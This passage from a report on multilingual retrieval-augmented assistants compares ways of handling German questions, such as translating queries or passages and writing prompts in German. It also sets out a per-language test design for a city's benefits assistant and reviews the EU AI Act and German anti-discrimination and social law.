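| Search in many languages | 63.7 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Search in many languages, passages translated into English | 66.6 | 67.0 | 65.3 |

Translating the question into English worked about as well as searching in the user's language, but searching in many languages worked better than either. These results come from Wikipedia, which has about twice as many English passages as German ones. Translating the question would probably work less well in a firm with more German documents than English ones.

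The main new error is a mistranslation that sends the search to the wrong subject. One Spanish question was about who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", a Spanish name for the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". Google Translate produced "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the search returned articles about Peter Pan instead of Mozart.

The names of German benefits can cause the same mistake. "Kindergeld" is the general child benefit, and "Kinderzuschlag" is an additional payment for families on low incomes. If the translator writes "child benefit" for both, the search finds the wrong rules, and the assistant may give a fluent and faithful answer about the wrong payment.

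Translating the questions with GPT-4o, a better translator than Google, raised average accuracy on MKQA only slightly, from 46.5% to 48.3%, when GPT-4o also wrote the answers. A glossary of the organisation's own terms could prevent the most predictable translation mistakes. Searching with the original question as well as the translation gives the system a chance to find the right passage even when the translation is wrong.

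### Translating the passages

The system can instead search in many languages and translate the passages it finds into English before the generator reads them. The generator still answers in the user's language. Ranaldi and colleagues recommend this method, and for GPT-4o they publish results by language:

| Question language | Passages as found (%) | Passages translated into English (%) | Gain (points) |
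|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.8 | 74.4 | 0.6 |
| German | 71.4 | 72.6 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 68.6 | 70.9 | 2.3 |
| Finnish | 60.4 | 65.3 | 4.9 |
| Korean | 41.3 | 49.6 | 8.3 |

German gained 1.2 points, and the language gap narrowed from 2.4 points to 1.8. Korean gained far more. The method mostly helps with languages the model handles less well, and GPT-4o already handles German well.

Even the small German gain is uncertain. The paper's counts suggest 800 questions per language, so 1.2 points is ten questions. A paired test would find that difference significant only if the two methods had different outcomes on no more than 26 questions. Another reason for doubt is that the English score rose by 0.6 points, although almost 99% of the passages for English questions were already in English and translation had very little to change.

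When the team translated all the answers into English before scoring them, the passage translations still added about 3 points for Command R and Llama 3 8B in the languages with plenty of text, as they had before. So the gain apparently doesn't come only from fewer answers in the wrong language.

Translated passages can also make answers worse. In another run, GPT-4o answered English questions from passages translated into German, and its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 74.4% from English passages. Either the translations lost information or GPT-4o used the German text less well.

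Translating retrieved passages takes much more work than translating a question. With five passages of 200 tokens, the system has to translate about 1,000 tokens while the user waits for it to start answering. The organisation could translate its whole collection in advance, but then it would have to retranslate each page whenever it changed.

When a German user asks about German documents, the method also translates the rule twice, from German into English and back. "Kinderzuschlag" could come back as "Kinderbeihilfe", which is not the name on the application form. A gain of about one point hardly justifies that risk for official or technical texts. The method makes more sense when the passages are in several languages and the generator is weak in some of them.

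### Writing the prompt in German

Many systems use English instructions for every user. Chirkova and colleagues, who measured how often Command R answered in English, got the best results when they translated the instructions into the user's language and named that language in them.

This costs very little, since a translator is needed only once. But the organisation must then maintain two prompts. If someone adds a rule about deadlines to the English prompt and forgets the German one, German users get a different service. The developers also need to include the German refusal sentence in any program that counts abstentions.

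How much a German prompt can help depends on how often a model answers in the wrong language, so in XRAG it might have helped Mistral Large considerably but Command R+ hardly at all. Forcing a model to reason in German sometimes lowered the quality of its answers, but a German prompt need not do this.

### A test before release

The city can't tell from published averages which remedy its own system needs. It can find out by running its own test, and it should set the passing scores before anyone sees the results.

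The questions should come from real German-speaking users' emails, telephone notes or search logs, with personal details removed. Testers should keep spelling mistakes and bare keywords. They should also keep questions that the guidance does not answer, because the share of these shows how often a model should abstain. If there are too few to measure abstention, testers can add more but should report the added ones separately.

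The number of questions the city needs depends on its standard of fairness. If the assistant answers 84% correctly, about 320 answerable questions put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 80%. Comparing rates of serious errors takes more questions, about 740 in each language for a difference between 5% and 3% to be statistically significant. If the assistant makes 9 serious errors on 300 German questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.6%.

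For each answerable question, someone who knows the guidance marks the passages that contain the answer. The testers record whether the search found one, then run the generator again with the right passage supplied. The city's results might look like this:

| Measure | English (%) | German (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95 | 88 |
| Correct answers, whole system | 90 | 84 |
| Correct answers, right passage supplied | 94 | 94 |

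Here the generator does equally well in both languages, so the city should improve the German search, perhaps with compound splitting or a better embedding model. A different language model or a German prompt would do little to close this gap.

Graders should sort the responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and separately mark answers in the wrong language. They should also mark which wrong answers could cause the user to lose money or a legal right. For unanswerable questions, they should record whether the assistant declined to answer or invented an answer.

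An LLM judge can do much of the first grading if people check it in German. Suppose it marks 350 of 400 German answers as correct and rejects 50. People then grade all 50 rejected answers and a random 100 of the accepted ones. They find that 10 of the rejected answers were right and 6 of the 100 accepted ones were wrong. The estimated accuracy is

(350 × 0.94 + 10) / 400 = 0.85

compared with the 87.5% that the judge reported. This takes 150 human grades instead of 400, but the estimate is rough. Six errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, which puts accuracy on these 400 answers between roughly 79% and 88%. People should therefore read every accepted answer about deadlines or amounts of money, where a missed error does the most harm. The English answers need the same check.

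The city should publish the results for each language, with the number of questions, the date and the model version. A single average can hide a serious problem. If one question in ten is in German, a fall in German accuracy from 84% to 74% lowers overall accuracy by only one point, from 89.4% to 88.4%.

The city should retest the system in both languages after any change to the model, the search, the prompt or how it splits documents. If the model is closed, the city should also repeat the test periodically.

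### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements only for high-risk systems. Article 15 of the 2024 text requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider, usually the developer, must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of intended users.

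Neither article sets a percentage or requires equal accuracy across languages. Still, a provider that sells a high-risk system for German speakers and declares only its English accuracy would struggle to defend that. A recital (an explanatory passage without binding force of its own) adds that the instructions should be in a language that the organisations using the system easily understand, but this does not apply to the system's answers.

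Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The city's assistant is probably not high-risk if it only explains the rules, but it could become so if it assesses whether a particular person qualifies. Ordinary assistants for staff handbooks, machine manuals or examination rules are generally not high-risk. Software that helps doctors choose a treatment may be high-risk if it counts as a medical device.

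Even for high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* lists it as in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules to these dates, as given in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III
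- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices

The delay is partly because the European standards bodies are late. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, so providers have no agreed measure of "appropriate" accuracy. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They include a duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but no general duty to answer correctly.

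Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz) covers discrimination based on race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity, but not language. Unequal treatment based on language can still be indirect discrimination by ethnic origin if it puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage without good reason. German speakers in Germany would struggle to show this because they include people of every origin.

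Neither law therefore requires a private firm whose assistant answers from a handbook or manual to make the answers as accurate in German as in English, to test the two languages separately, or to publish the results. The firm may still be liable under its contracts or general civil law for harm from a wrong answer in either language.

Public authorities, by contrast, must follow Article 3 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which forbids them to disadvantage anyone because of their language. Berlin's anti-discrimination law for public bodies also covers language. Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for an assistant, and it is an open question whether a 6-point gap would count as a disadvantage.

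The Social Code gives everyone a right to advice from the responsible authority about their social rights and duties. If someone loses a benefit because that authority gave them wrong advice, the courts can order it to treat them as if the advice had been right. The city might therefore be responsible for a wrong deadline its assistant gives, even if the assistant is equally accurate in both languages.
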